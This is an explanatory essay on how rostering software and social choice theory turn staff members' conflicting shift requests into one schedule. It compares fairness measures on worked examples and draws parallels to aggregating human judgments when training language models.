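# Aggregating many people's preferences in AI systems: lessons from fair staff scheduling

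## What does it mean to aggregate preferences, and why study staff scheduling?

Aggregating preferences means turning what several people want into one decision that holds for all of them. Voters do this in elections, and hospital managers do it every few weeks when they draw up a roster, which assigns named staff to shifts over a planning period. Suppose two nurses, Amira and Joan, ask for the same Saturday off, and the ward can spare only one of them. Amira has a family wedding, and Joan is tired after working the last three Saturdays. Both requests are reasonable, but a manager or a piece of software has to choose between them. Developers of AI language models face a similar problem, because the people whose judgments shape a model want different things from it.

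Economists and philosophers use "preference" to mean a ranking. For example, Amira would rather have Saturday off than Sunday, and Sunday off than neither. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome, higher for outcomes the person likes better. On the weaker, "ordinal" reading, only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 900, 2, 1 describe the same person. On the stronger, "cardinal" reading, the gaps matter too, so 900, 2, 1 describes someone who cares enormously about getting their first choice and very little about which of the other two they get.

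An aggregation rule is a procedure that takes many people's preferences and returns one decision. "Whoever asked first gets the day" is an aggregation rule, and so is tossing a coin. A manager who decides by feel is in effect following an unwritten one. Social choice theory is the field that studies these rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field to Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, two eighteenth-century Frenchmen who worked on voting.

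A hard constraint is a rule that every acceptable roster must satisfy, whatever the staff want, such as a minimum number of nurses on each shift or the legally required rest between shifts. A soft constraint is a wish or target that the roster may break, but doing so adds a penalty. Researchers usually model requests for days off as soft constraints, according to the review *Fairness Aspects in Personnel Scheduling* (Wolbeck, 2019). Each employee's penalties add up to a penalty score, and a higher score means the roster meets that person's wishes less well. On the disputed Saturday, the staffing minimum is a hard constraint and both requests are soft constraints, so the aggregation rule determines whose penalty score goes up.

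### Who wants it more?

Giving the Saturday off to the nurse who wants it more requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which is hard. If Amira puts the gain from having the day off at 6 and Joan puts it at 4, each on their own scale, maximizing total utility gives Amira the day. But doubling every number on Joan's scale would describe Joan's preferences equally well, since the order stays the same and the gaps keep their proportions. Joan's gain would then be 8, and the same rule would give Joan the Saturday, though Joan's preferences haven't changed. In general, if a utility function *u* fits a person's preferences, so does *a·u + b* for any positive *a* and any *b*. A sum across several people therefore depends on which *a* someone chose for each of them, and their preferences don't determine that choice.

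Economists have long questioned whether one person's preferences can be compared with another's. William Stanley Jevons argued in 1871 that people weigh a motive only against other motives in their own mind, never against those in someone else's. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins held that any comparison of one person's gain with another's is a value judgment, which science cannot certify. Yet his *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a 1938 comment on a paper by the economist Roy Harrod, also played down the dispute and called its practical implications slender. That may be true for economists, but a manager who accepts that nobody can compare Amira's wish with Joan's still has to choose one of them to work on Saturday.

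Using rankings alone avoids the difficulty only up to a point. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet four mild-looking demands together. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, follow the group wherever it is unanimous, order any two options based only on how people order those two, and not let one person get their way on every question regardless of the others. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to give the rule richer information, including the comparisons between people that Robbins thought science could not provide.

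Different rules require different comparisons between people. Adding up utilities requires someone to judge whether Amira gains more from the free Saturday than Joan loses by working it. A rule that protects whoever is worst off instead requires a judgment about which of them is worse off to begin with.

So there is no neutral way to decide who gets the Saturday off. "First to ask" favours people who can plan months ahead, seniority favours long service, and a coin toss treats a wedding and a lie-in as equal claims. More careful schemes also build in a judgment about how to weigh people's claims. Wolbeck describes a system by Alsheddy and Tsang that lets each employee spread 100 points over the shifts they want. This gives everybody's wishes the same total weight, including those of a colleague who barely minds when they work. That may well be a good rule, but it isn't based on any measurement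 of how strongly people feel.

### Three ways to make a roster

Hospitals have traditionally scheduled staff in one of three ways, which differ in when, if ever, the clash over Saturday becomes apparent.

The oldest of them is the fixed repeating pattern, or cyclic schedule, which hospitals have used for nurses since the 1960s. Everyone works the same sequence of shifts but starts at a different point in it. *Efficient generation of rotating workforce schedules* (Musliu, Gärtner and Slany, 2000) includes an example for nine employees, a table in which each of the nine rows is one week of day, afternoon and night shifts with days off between. Each employee starts on a different row, moves to the next row each week, and is back at the start after nine weeks. Over the full cycle, each employee works 40 shifts, 13 of them at night, and gets three completely free weekends.

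This pattern treats the nine people about as equally as a schedule can, and staff know their shifts far enough ahead to plan around them. But it cannot accommodate individual requests. If the wedding falls in a week when Amira's row has a Saturday shift, she has to work unless a colleague agrees to swap. Musliu and colleagues acknowledge that a rotating schedule cannot take account of individual preferences, so its designers aim for a pattern that suits employees on average.

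Self-scheduling goes to the other extreme. Staff choose their own shifts, and someone resolves the clashes afterwards. St George's Hospital in London was using it by 1963, but the idea attracted little interest until the 1980s. If Amira and Joan both leave Saturday blank, for example, the ward is a nurse short. Wolbeck's review includes a warning that fitting the individual plans together can be as hard as writing a roster from nothing. Staff also tend to break the rules about their own hours, because they do not have them all in mind when they choose. A manager or an algorithm then has to repair the result. This repair still applies an aggregation rule, and Wolbeck judges that it determines how fair the roster is.

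In preference scheduling, staff state their wishes before anyone draws up the roster. A program then searches for a roster that satisfies the hard constraints and scores well on some measure of how well it meets those wishes. The question of fairness formulas is which measure to use. Wolbeck dates the first published studies to 1976, when two appeared in the same issue of the journal *Operations Research*.

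Warner's *Scheduling Nursing Personnel According to Nursing Preference* assigned numbers to individual nurses' preferences about how many days to work in a row, how to rotate between shifts, and which days to have off. Those numbers formed the objective, the quantity that the program optimizes. The constraints were the minimum number of nurses at each skill level for every day and shift of a four- or six-week period. Nursing units in several hospitals adopted the system.

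The other study, Miller, Pierskalla and Rath's *Nurse Scheduling Using Mathematical Programming*, instead set firm limits on each nurse's schedule and, within those limits, traded staffing coverage against individual nurses' preferences. The three researchers tried the method for six months on one hospital unit and compared its rosters with the hospital's own.

The difference affects who works on the Saturday in question. Under Warner's design the staffing minimum is fixed, so either Amira or Joan has to work. Under the design of Miller and colleagues, both could stay at home if the program gives a smaller penalty for being one nurse short than for refusing a request. Somebody decides which rules are hard and which are soft, and people who want the same Saturday off, or who will be patients that day, might decide differently.

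In 1980, *Some Remarks on Scheduling Nursing Personnel*, a technical note in the same journal, identified inconsistencies in Warner's formulation and proposed a different objective function. Within four years of the first publications, researchers already disagreed about what the program should try to achieve.

Wolbeck concludes that preference scheduling has the greatest potential to produce a fair roster and that cyclic scheduling falls short. This is right if fairness includes considering what each person wants. But if fairness means identical treatment, the nine-row table is almost perfectly fair, and preference scheduling is less fair.

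### The same problem in language models

Training a language model on human judgments also means combining preferences that conflict. In the usual method, people read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use those marks to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then use its scores to train the language model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this method treats disagreement as noise around an answer everyone would accept. When people want different things, reducing their judgments to one score is preference aggregation, so the training procedure contains an aggregation rule whether or not anybody chose it. Comparing the strength of different people's preferences is again a problem. If the judges split evenly between two answers, they may all be nearly indifferent or they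 may hold strong, opposing views, and a single comparison from each person cannot distinguish the two cases. Some researchers have responded by pursuing pluralistic alignment, the aim that AI systems reflect people's differing values rather than one averaged view.

### Why look at rosters?

Voting is the more familiar model for collective decisions, and much of the theory comes from studying it. Staff scheduling is also a good place to see how an aggregation rule affects the people subject to it.

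One reason to study staff scheduling is that staff care about the result. More than a fifth of European workers are in shift systems, according to a 2001 figure that Wolbeck cites, and rosters that staff perceive as unfair can lead to bickering, absence, resignations and strikes. Researchers at New York University interviewed 16 nurses and nurse managers, and the main theme of the interviews became the title of the university's report, *Scheduling is Everything*. The nurses connected their schedules with their health, their satisfaction at work and whether they meant to stay. Sixteen interviews cannot establish how common such views are. Kossek and colleagues cite a study in which half of the nurses said that work chronically interfered with their family life, though a roster is surely only one cause of that.

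The rules are also explicit. Anyone can check whether a roster has enough nurses on Saturday night, and anyone with the list of requests can count how many were refused, and whose. Researchers can therefore run two aggregation rules on the same month's requests and compare how Amira and Joan fare under each. The same people face the decision again in four or six weeks, so a nurse whose request for this Saturday is refused may have a stronger claim to the next one, and a rule that looks harmless in a single month can fail the same person every time.

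Finally, studies of staff scheduling show what happens to staff when the method changes. Researchers have followed hospitals that introduced self-scheduling, and there are enough studies for a systematic review. That review, *What is the impact of self-scheduling on the patient, employee and organisation?*, treats starting and maintaining such a system as a major challenge for managers. A theorem about voting can establish which properties a rule has, but not whether the people who live under the rule are content with it.

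Lessons from the ward may still not hold for a language model, so each one needs testing against evidence from both fields. A roster covers a known group of people whose requests are all on file. Halpern and colleagues stress that a language model learns from a small sample of judges, but must then serve a much wider population, responding to prompts nobody has reviewed with answers nobody has compared. A scheduling rule that works because the manager knows what both Amira and Joan asked for could fail badly when most of the people affected were never asked.

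## How does software turn conflicting requests into one roster?

Most scheduling programs treat a roster as a list of yes/no questions, such as whether Amira works the late shift on Saturday. Each question is a variable *x*ᵢⱼₖ, which equals 1 if employee *i* works shift *k* on day *j* and 0 otherwise. A ward with 20 nurses, 28 days and three shifts a day has 1,680 of these variables, and every way of filling them in is a candidate roster.

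Hard constraints are equations and inequalities that the variables have to satisfy. Smet, Brucker and colleagues (2016), in *Polynomially solvable personnel rostering problems*, set out the basic ones:

- Coverage: for each day and shift, the sum of *x*ᵢⱼₖ over all employees lies between a minimum and a maximum.
- One shift a day: for each employee and day, the sum over shifts is at most 1.
- Qualifications: *x*ᵢⱼₖ = 0 wherever employee *i* lacks the skill for shift *k*.
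- Contract: each employee's total over the whole period equals the number of days they have to work.

Rest rules limit which shifts a person can work on consecutive days. If an early shift after a late one leaves too little time to sleep, the two variables for those shifts may add up to at most 1, so the same person can't be assigned both. The benchmark problems of the *Second International Nurse Rostering Competition (INRC-II)* (2015) include a matrix of such forbidden shift sequences.

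The program gives every possible assignment a penalty that reflects staff requests, then looks for the roster with the smallest total penalty. If Joan has asked for Saturday off, each Saturday shift carries a higher penalty for her. For a target that involves several people, such as having two managers on site, the program uses a variable to measure any shortfall, multiplies it by a weight, and adds the result to the total.

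Somebody has to choose the weights. *Development and operational deployment of a staff rostering system using mathematical optimisation* (Kobayashi, Matsumura and Moriguchi, 2026) lists all of them for a system that the waterworks of Suita, a Japanese city, has used since May 2026. A day with one manager instead of two adds a penalty of 1. If the gap between the people with the most and fewest public holidays off in a month exceeds one day, each extra day adds 400,000. One manager is compulsory, so the missing second manager can add at most 245 over the 245 days of the researchers' test, which is always less than the penalty for one extra day of holiday inequality. The researchers chose these numbers through trial runs and by consulting the employee who prepares the roster, and kept them once operational staff judged the results acceptable.

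Systems also differ in what they let staff ask for. The Suita program reads a file of requested days off but doesn't use it in the constraints or the objective. Leave enters the solver only as a fixed entry that someone has already confirmed, so people settle any conflicts over leave before the program runs. *A General Framework for Physician Rostering Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Meier, Boeckmann and Thielen, 2025) describes a system that one cardiology department now uses every month. Physicians can mark a duty on a given day as strongly desired, desired, undesired or impossible. "Impossible" becomes a hard constraint, while the other marks only add to or subtract from the objective. Departments limit how many marks physicians can use. One internal medicine department allows each physician three impossible days and ten undesired days a month.

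### Three nurses and three nights

Ana, Ben and Chloe each have to work one night of a long weekend. Their penalties are:

| | Friday | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | 5 | 8 |

Chloe is newly trained, so the ward has a rule that whenever she works any night but the last, Ana must work the next one. Two inequalities represent this rule in the model. The variable for Chloe on Friday may not exceed the one for Ana on Saturday, and the variable for Chloe on Saturday may not exceed the one for Ana on Sunday.

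There are six ways to share out the nights:

| Friday | Saturday | Sunday | Penalties (Ana, Ben, Chloe) | Total | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Chloe | (0, 1, 8) | 9 | yes |
| Ana | Chloe | Ben | (0, 4, 5) | 9 | no |
| Ben | Ana | Chloe | (4, 3, 8) | 15 | yes |
| Ben | Chloe | Ana | (2, 3, 5) | 10 | yes |
| Chloe | Ana | Ben | (4, 4, 4) | 12 | yes |
| Chloe | Ben | Ana | (2, 1, 4) | 7 | no |

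The rule removes two rosters, including the one with the lowest total. Of the four that remain, (4, 3, 8) is worse than (2, 3, 5) for Ana and Chloe and the same for Ben, so the ward has no reason to choose it. Economists would say (4, 3, 8) is not Pareto efficient, because the ward can change it to help someone without hurting anyone. The choice among the other three depends on what the ward means by fair.

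The rule, which seems to be about patient safety, also shifts burdens between the nurses. A program that minimizes the total penalty would pick (2, 1, 4) without the rule but picks (0, 1, 8) with it. Ana's penalty falls by two points, Ben's stays the same, and Chloe's doubles. The rule also changes which compromises seem reasonable. Without it, a ward would have no reason to consider (2, 3, 5) or (4, 4, 4), because the forbidden (2, 1, 4) is at least as good as either of them for every nurse.

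If the ward made the rule soft, with a penalty *w* for breaking it, the roster (2, 1, 4) would total 7 + *w*, and the best roster that keeps the rule would still total 9. The program picks the lowest total, so it would break the rule whenever *w* was below 2. By making the rule hard, the ward decides that no amount of inconvenience to Chloe could justify an exception. That may be right for a safety rule, but the decision weighs Chloe's interests as well as patients' safety.

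Hard constraints can give one person more work than another even when nobody has expressed a preference. Nießen and Paschmanns (2024) give an example in *The Days On Days Off Scheduling Problem* with two workers, who must each work at least two days in a row and then rest for at least two. The site needs 0, 1, 2, 1 and 1 workers on successive days, and then the pattern repeats. Say Ana covers day two alone and Ben joins her on day three. Only one worker is needed on day four, and it has to be Ben because he has worked just one day. Ana must then rest for at least two days, so Ben works day five as well. Both are off on day six. The site needs one worker again on day seven, and it has to be Ana because Ben has rested for only one day. Ben therefore works three days for every two of Ana's for as long as the pattern lasts, although the same rules apply to both.

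### Why the problem is hard to compute

A program can't list every roster the way the table does for three nurses, because even one nurse with four options a day (early, late, night or off) has 4²⁸ possible four-week schedules, about 72 quadrillion. But a large number of candidates doesn't by itself make a problem hard. Smet and colleagues showed that the basic model, with wishes, coverage, qualifications and contract days but no rest rules, is equivalent to finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. Each unit goes from a shift to a person who can work it, and that person's penalty takes the place of the shipping cost. Fast methods for such network problems have existed for decades, so adding up people's conflicting wishes and finding the best total is the computationally easy part of rostering.

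Rules about sequences of days make rostering difficult. *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* (2026) cites a proof by den Hartog and colleagues that coverage requirements and forbidden shift sequences are enough to make nurse rostering NP-hard. This means that a fast method for solving every case of nurse rostering would also give fast methods for a very large family of other problems, many of which have no known fast method.

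Nobody knows a fast method that works for every roster of this kind, and the proof by Nießen and Paschmanns, which replaced an earlier, faulty one, shows why. Suppose two workers must cover 28 days. Each may work at most 11 days, in stretches of at least three. The site needs exactly one worker at a time, in runs of 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 days, with an empty day after each run. The workers can't split a run, because one part would be too short. The runs total 22 days, so each worker must take whole runs that add up to exactly 11. One can take 3 + 3 + 5 and the other 3 + 4 + 4. With 100 workers and 300 runs, this becomes a packing problem for which nobody knows a fast general method. A fast method for every roster of this kind would solve that packing problem too.

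An integer programming solver first drops the requirement that every variable be 0 or 1, so Ana might work half of Friday. This relaxed problem is much easier to solve, and its lowest total is a lower bound on the total for any real roster. The solver then splits the problem into two versions, one in which Ana works Friday and one in which she doesn't, and repeats the process in each. It discards a branch whenever the branch's bound is worse than the total for the best complete roster found so far. If time runs out, no other roster can be better than the best one found by more than the "optimality gap", the difference between that roster's total and the best remaining bound.

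Column generation builds a roster from individual people's complete monthly schedules instead of single shifts. Each schedule can already respect that person's rest rules, so the main problem only has to pick one schedule per person and cover all the shifts. There are far too many schedules to list, so the solver starts with a few. It calculates a value for each shift, which is high where cover is scarce, and uses these values to search for a new schedule that would improve the total. When no such schedule exists, the relaxed problem is solved. Bard and Purnomo (2005) used this method to schedule nurses by preference.

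Heuristics don't guarantee the lowest total. A typical one starts from a roster, swaps two people's shifts, keeps the change if the total falls, and repeats this until no swap helps. Suppose it starts from (2, 3, 5) in the example. Swapping Ana and Chloe raises the total to 15, and the other two swaps break the rule about Chloe. The search stops at a total of 10, although (0, 1, 8) has a total of 9. More elaborate heuristics, such as tabu search, accept some swaps that make the roster worse in order to escape dead ends like this one. If the search gets stuck, Chloe's penalty is 5 instead of 8, so the choice of algorithm can affect who gets the bad night.

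NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, and many real rosters are manageable. The model of Meier and colleagues has about 400,000 variables and a million constraints, yet free software on a laptop came within 3% of the optimum in under nine minutes for every month they tested. The Suita system found a provably optimal roster for 14 staff over 245 days in about three minutes. The model in *Bi-Objective Receding-Horizon Scheduling of Nurses and Hospital Service Robots* covers a single day, but it ran out of time on its largest test cases, with an optimality gap of up to 28%.

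### Seniority instead of a sum

Some airlines use preferential bidding, which serves pilots in order of seniority instead of adding up different people's penalties. *The Preferential Bidding System at Air Canada* describes a system in use there since May 1995. Each crew member submits weighted bids, which determine that person's score for every possible monthly schedule. Starting with the most senior person, the system solves an integer program to find each person's highest-scoring schedule from the trips still available that also lets everyone more junior cover the trips left over. It may never improve a junior crew member's schedule by making a more senior one's worse.

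This is a version of serial dictatorship, in which people choose in order and each takes the best of what remains, but here the rest of the roster also limits the choice. In the example of the three nurses, if Chloe is the most senior, she takes Friday. Ben would then like Saturday, but Ana has to follow Chloe, so Ben gets Sunday and the result is (4, 4, 4). If Ana or Ben chooses first, the result is (0, 1, 8). No order of seniority produces (2, 3, 5). In that roster everyone gives up their favourite night, but Ana and Ben give up less than they would under (4, 4, 4).

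A senior pilot may have several schedules tied for the top score, and the choice among them can decide what a junior pilot gets. *An Exact Solution Approach for the Preferential Bidding System Problem* therefore lists all the schedules that reach a person's best score. On real airline data, this approach could produce substantially better rosters than the best earlier method in a similar computing time.

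*Pilot Schedulers Compare PBS Notes* (Perkinson, 2026) reports that most pilot groups in the Air Line Pilots Association, a North American union, now build their monthly schedules by bidding, and that Air Canada's group still does. Pilots can ask for particular days off or start times that suit their commute, and can list trips they want or want to avoid. These requests can conflict, and a pilot who gets all of them can still end up exhausted. At a union workshop in May 2026, JetBlue captain Doug Marchese warned that schedules can become unmanageable when the software grants conflicting preferences, because it doesn't always account for workload.

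### When no roster satisfies every rule

Suppose Amira and Joan both mark the same Saturday as impossible, and the ward can spare only one of them. No roster satisfies every hard constraint, so an ordinary solver reports that the problem has no solution. The ward still has to open that Saturday, so the roster has to break at least one constraint.

In Suita, if the normal model has no solution, the program tries again and lets people have fewer weekly days off than they should, with a penalty of a billion points per missing day. It keeps every other hard constraint. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by moving the monthly staff meeting from a Thursday to a Monday, which made the normal model unsolvable. The fallback roster gave five people one day off instead of two in a week of September. The researchers did not check whether five other people could have lost a day instead. The penalty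 depends only on the total number of missing days, so taking two days from one person counts the same as taking one day from each of two people. The program flags the shortages, and the office uses the roster as a draft for deciding what to change. If the other hard constraints conflict with each other, the program produces no roster.

By contrast, the cardiology department's planners let duties go unfilled from the start because the department is so short of physicians. Physicians from other departments or expensive outside staff cover the gaps. Over four months, the model left about 15 duties a month unassigned. Filling duties still takes priority over physicians' wishes, so physicians there got 9 of the 23 duties a month that they strongly desired, compared with 12 of 24 in the better-staffed internal medicine department.

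A scheduling program for a care home in Kagoshima, Japan, nearly reverses Suita's order. *A Study on Constraint Extraction and Exception Exclusion in Care Worker Scheduling* (Suenaga, Furuta and Ono, 2025) describes how the program starts by forbidding any sequence of shifts the home hasn't used before. If no roster exists, it first allows unfamiliar seven-day sequences, then six-day ones, and so on. It drops staff requests, one at a time, only if that fails. In five of the twelve months tested, the program found a roster without relaxing the ban, and in the rest it never had to allow unfamiliar sequences shorter than four days. It granted every request, whereas the manager's own rosters had refused about two requested days off a month. The comparison somewhat favors the program because the researchers had merged the home's many day shifts into one type.

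So a shortage leads to compromises on rest days in Suita, on budgets and wishes in the cardiology department, and on the manager's habits in the care home. The staff as a group don't set the order of priority in any of the three. Meier and colleagues' software makes this division explicit by giving physicians accounts to enter preferences and view the roster, and planners accounts that also let them set the rules and their weights.

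### Where the rules come from

The long interviews needed to write down a care home's rules have put managers off scheduling software. Suenaga and colleagues therefore extracted most of the rules from 36 months of past rosters. Their program records which sequences of two to seven days each person has worked, how many shifts of each type they work in a month, and how many people the home uses on each day of the week. It then uses these records to define what a new roster is allowed to contain.

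A program that learns from past rosters can turn an emergency measure into a rule. If someone once went straight from a night shift to a day shift because three colleagues were ill, the program would learn that this is acceptable. The researchers therefore excluded days when the available staff numbered less than 1.25 times the number needed, and staff who had asked for leave on more than half the days in a month. This cut the number of personal shift patterns from 5,867 to 4,953, and the resulting rosters had fewer long runs of day shifts. These exclusions don't correct routine unfairness. If one carer has always worked more nights than the others, the extracted rules will preserve that imbalance to within one shift a month. The researchers had also drafted the past rosters, which the manager then corrected, so the program partly learned from its own developers' earlier work.

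A language model can also help to write the rules from a description in ordinary prose. Li, Zhang and Mak-Hau (2025), in *An LLM-powered MILP modelling engine for workforce scheduling guided by expert knowledge*, tested this on 20 staffing problems. In their system, the language model matches each sentence to a list of standard components and picks out the numbers, then fixed templates written by experts produce the formulas. The system got 90% of the problems right in each of five trials, while the same language model, GPT-4o, never got more than 55% on its own. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's models are far stronger, so the gap may well have closed. The problems also covered only how many people to put on each shift, so they involved no clashes between named colleagues. *MAPLE* (2026) comes closer to real ward scheduling. Its language-model planner revises a week's roster for 38 nurses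 as requests such as "N010 requests D2 off if possible" arrive one by one, treating coverage as a hard constraint and the requests as soft ones.

The mistakes in Li and colleagues' test are more informative than the percentages. One problem required at least half the employees to have the weekend off. The language model instead counted the people whose run of shifts *started* on Saturday or Sunday, and the templates turned this into a constraint that looked valid. A solver would have satisfied it, and the wrong people would have worked the weekend. The researchers noticed the error because they already knew the correct answer to every problem, but a ward manager would not have those answers.

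## What makes a roster fair?

The ward's rules left three sensible ways to share out the long weekend among Ana, Ben and Chloe, with penalties of (0, 1, 8), (2, 3, 5) and (4, 4, 4). Researchers have proposed many measures of fairness, and each of these rosters is best on at least one of them.

Write *p*ᵢ for person *i*'s penalty score, *p̄* for the average penalty and *n* for the number of people. The main measures are:

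- Sum: minimize Σ*p*ᵢ, the total penalty.
- Min-max rule: minimize max *p*ᵢ, the penalty of the worst-off person.
- Range: minimize max *p*ᵢ − min *p*ᵢ, the gap between the worst-off and the best-off.
- Mean deviation: minimize Σ|*p*ᵢ − *p̄*|, the total distance of people's penalties from the average.
- Sum of squares: minimize Σ*p*ᵢ², so that large penalties count for more than their size.
- Jain's index: maximize (Σ*p*ᵢ)² / (*n* · Σ*p*ᵢ²). It runs from 1/*n*, when one person bears the whole penalty, to 1, when everyone bears the same.
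- Nash welfare: maximize the product of everyone's utilities. In the example, a nurse's utility is 10 minus the penalty.
- Envy-freeness: a roster passes this test if nobody would rather have a colleague's shifts than their own.

A fourth roster shows what these measures leave out. Suppose the ward assigns nights as in (4, 4, 4) but also makes each nurse stay an extra hour for no purpose, which raises the penalties to (5, 5, 5).

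| | (0, 1, 8) | (2, 3, 5) | (4, 4, 4) | (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 9 | 10 | 12 | 15 |
| Highest penalty | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Range | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean deviation | 10 | 3.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of squares | 65 | 38 | 48 | 75 |
| Jain's index | 0.42 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash welfare | 180 | 280 | 216 | 125 |
| Nurses who envy someone | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

### Equally badly off

The range, the mean deviation and Jain's index measure only how evenly the penalties fall, so they give (4, 4, 4) and (5, 5, 5) the same perfect score, although everyone is worse off in the second. A program that minimized only the range could therefore give the nurses the pointless hour. Fuchs, Schimmelpfeng and Brunner (2025), in *A roadmap for integrating fairness in personnel planning and scheduling in hospitals*, warn that narrowing the range can give everyone a worse roster than a less equal solution would.

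Jain's index is also odd because it depends on the ratios between penalties, not their size. For three people, penalties of (0, 0, 1) get the lowest possible score and penalties of (9, 9, 9) get the highest. A ward that had nearly eliminated bad shifts could therefore score worse than one where everyone had many of them.

The range also leaves out everyone between the two extremes. The mean deviation includes everyone but can fail to show how badly one person fares. For example, penalties of (3, 3, 9, 9) and (0, 6, 6, 12) both have a mean deviation of 12, though the worst-off person is clearly worse off in the second. Some hospital models measure deviations from a fixed target instead of the average, and Fuchs and colleagues point out that this has a similar flaw. If a department has six more duties than its targets allow for, the total deviation is six whether one physician works all the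 extra duties or three physicians work two each.

One fix is to add the total penalty to the measure of spread. Adding it to the mean deviation gives 19 for (0, 1, 8), 13.3 for (2, 3, 5), 12 for (4, 4, 4) and 15 for (5, 5, 5). The program still chooses (4, 4, 4), but the extra hour in (5, 5, 5) now worsens the score.

### How much priority should the worst-off get?

The sum has the opposite weakness, since it stays the same however people share the penalties. Smet and Vanden Berghe, in *A study on fairness objectives for nurse rostering*, object that one nurse's very good roster can offset another's very bad one. In the roster (0, 1, 8), for example, the low penalties of the other two offset Chloe's 8. Wolbeck counts minimizing the sum as a fairness objective only if the penalties already reflect how people fared before.

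There is still an argument for minimizing the sum of the penalties. A nurse who had an equal chance of being Ana, Ben or Chloe would expect a penalty of 3 under (0, 1, 8), 3.3 under (2, 3, 5) and 4 under (4, 4, 4), and might well choose the first. But this argument doesn't apply to Chloe, who already knows she would get the penalty of 8.

The min-max rule puts the worst-off person first, an idea that both reviews trace to the philosopher John Rawls. It can make others much worse off for a small gain to that person. Moving from (2, 3, 5) to (4, 4, 4) lowers Chloe's penalty by one point but raises Ana's by two and Ben's by one. The rule also gives (2, 3, 5) and (5, 5, 5) the same score, because the highest penalty is 5 in both. To break such ties, a program can minimize the highest penalty, then the next highest, and so on. Fuchs and colleagues describe a model that does this with working hours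 until it can't reduce anybody's hours further.

The sum of squares is a compromise between the plain sum and the min-max rule. Raising a penalty from 0 to 1 adds one point, while raising it from 7 to 8 adds 15. Other powers are possible. With a power of 1, the measure is the sum, and as the power grows it behaves more like the min-max rule. In the example, (0, 1, 8) is best up to a power of about 1.2, (2, 3, 5) is best from there to about 4.4, and (4, 4, 4) is best beyond that. Somebody has to choose the power, and that choice sets how much priority the worst-off get.

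It is possible to rule out some rosters without making that choice. Glampedakis (2016), in *Fairness in Nurse Rostering Problem*, compares rosters with Lorenz curves, which economists use to study inequality. The generalized version takes account of totals as well as evenness. For penalties, one can start with the worst-off person and keep a running total:

| | Worst-off | Worst-off two | All three |
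|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 8) | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| (2, 3, 5) | 5 | 8 | 10 |
| (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If one roster's running totals are never higher than another's, it scores at least as well on every measure that meets three conditions: the score doesn't depend on who gets which penalty, it improves when penalties fall, and it never improves when a burden shifts to someone worse off. Both (2, 3, 5) and (4, 4, 4) beat (5, 5, 5) on this test. But none of the three original rosters beats another, because in each pair the roster with the lower penalty for the worst-off person has the higher total. People who accept all three conditions can therefore still disagree about which of these rosters is fairest.

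### What counts as zero?

Nash welfare has an advantage over the sum when nobody can compare the strength of different people's wishes. If Chloe doubled every number on her utility scale, the product would double for every roster, so the rosters' ranking would stay the same. Under the sum, doubling Joan's scale changed who got the Saturday off.

However, Nash welfare depends on where each scale starts. If utility is 30 minus the penalty instead of 10 minus the penalty, the products are 19,140 for (0, 1, 8), 18,900 for (2, 3, 5) and 17,576 for (4, 4, 4), so the most unequal roster wins. John Nash developed the idea in 1950 for two people bargaining, where zero is what each of them gets if the talks fail. It's much less clear what would happen to Ana, Ben and Chloe if they failed to agree, since somebody has to cover the ward whatever they decide.

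Wolbeck describes the related idea of proportional fairness. Between two people, an outcome is proportionally fair if no change would help one by a larger percentage than it would hurt the other. For three people, one adds up the percentage gains and losses. At (2, 3, 5) the utilities are 8, 7 and 5. Moving to (4, 4, 4) would lower Ana's utility by 25% and Ben's by 14%, and raise Chloe's by 20%. Moving to (0, 1, 8) would raise Ana's by 25% and Ben's by 29%, but lower Chloe's by 60%. The losses outweigh the gains both times, so (2, 3, 5) is proportionally fair. These percentages, too, would change if the utility scale had a different zero point.

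The starting point also matters for the min-max rule. The roster (4, 4, 4) gives all three nurses the same penalty, but it gives Chloe her favourite night and Ana and Ben their least favourite. Chloe's penalties are high for every night, either because weekend work is harder for her or because she marks more harshly. If the ward subtracts each nurse's lowest penalty and counts only the excess, (0, 1, 8) becomes (0, 0, 4), (2, 3, 5) becomes (2, 2, 1) and (4, 4, 4) becomes (4, 3, 0). Under the min-max rule, the ward would then choose (2, 3, 5). Which version is fairer depends on why Chloe's penalties are high, and the ward can't tell that from the numbers alone.

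### Envy

Envy-freeness avoids comparing one person's penalties with another's. Ana only compares her own night with Ben's and Chloe's, by her own standards. But Ana and Chloe both like Friday best and only one of them can have it, so no roster for this weekend is envy-free. Fuchs and colleagues note that nobody can guarantee envy-freeness when the things being shared are indivisible, as shifts are, and that researchers have developed many weaker versions for such cases.

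Counting envious people doesn't help much in judging whether a roster is fair. Under (0, 1, 8), only Chloe envies anyone, because Ana and Ben both have their favourite nights. Under (2, 3, 5), all three would rather have someone else's night. So the most unequal roster has the fewest envious people, and the count doesn't measure how strongly Chloe feels. The ward also can't always act on envy. Under (2, 3, 5), Ben would prefer Chloe's Saturday and Chloe would prefer Ben's Friday, but the safety rule forbids the swap.

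A roster without envy may still be unfair. Wolbeck cites the economist Randall Holcombe, who argues that people also judge a distribution by what each person has contributed, so an unequal one can be fair. A nurse who covered every night shift while a colleague was ill might reasonably expect more than an equal share of free weekends.

### Equal work or equal satisfaction?

All of these formulas need a number for each person, and it matters a great deal whether that number measures work or satisfaction. Balance requires everyone to receive the same amount of work over time, which anyone can check by counting hours, nights or weekends. Equal satisfaction requires the roster to meet everyone's wishes to the same degree, and only the staff can say what those wishes are.

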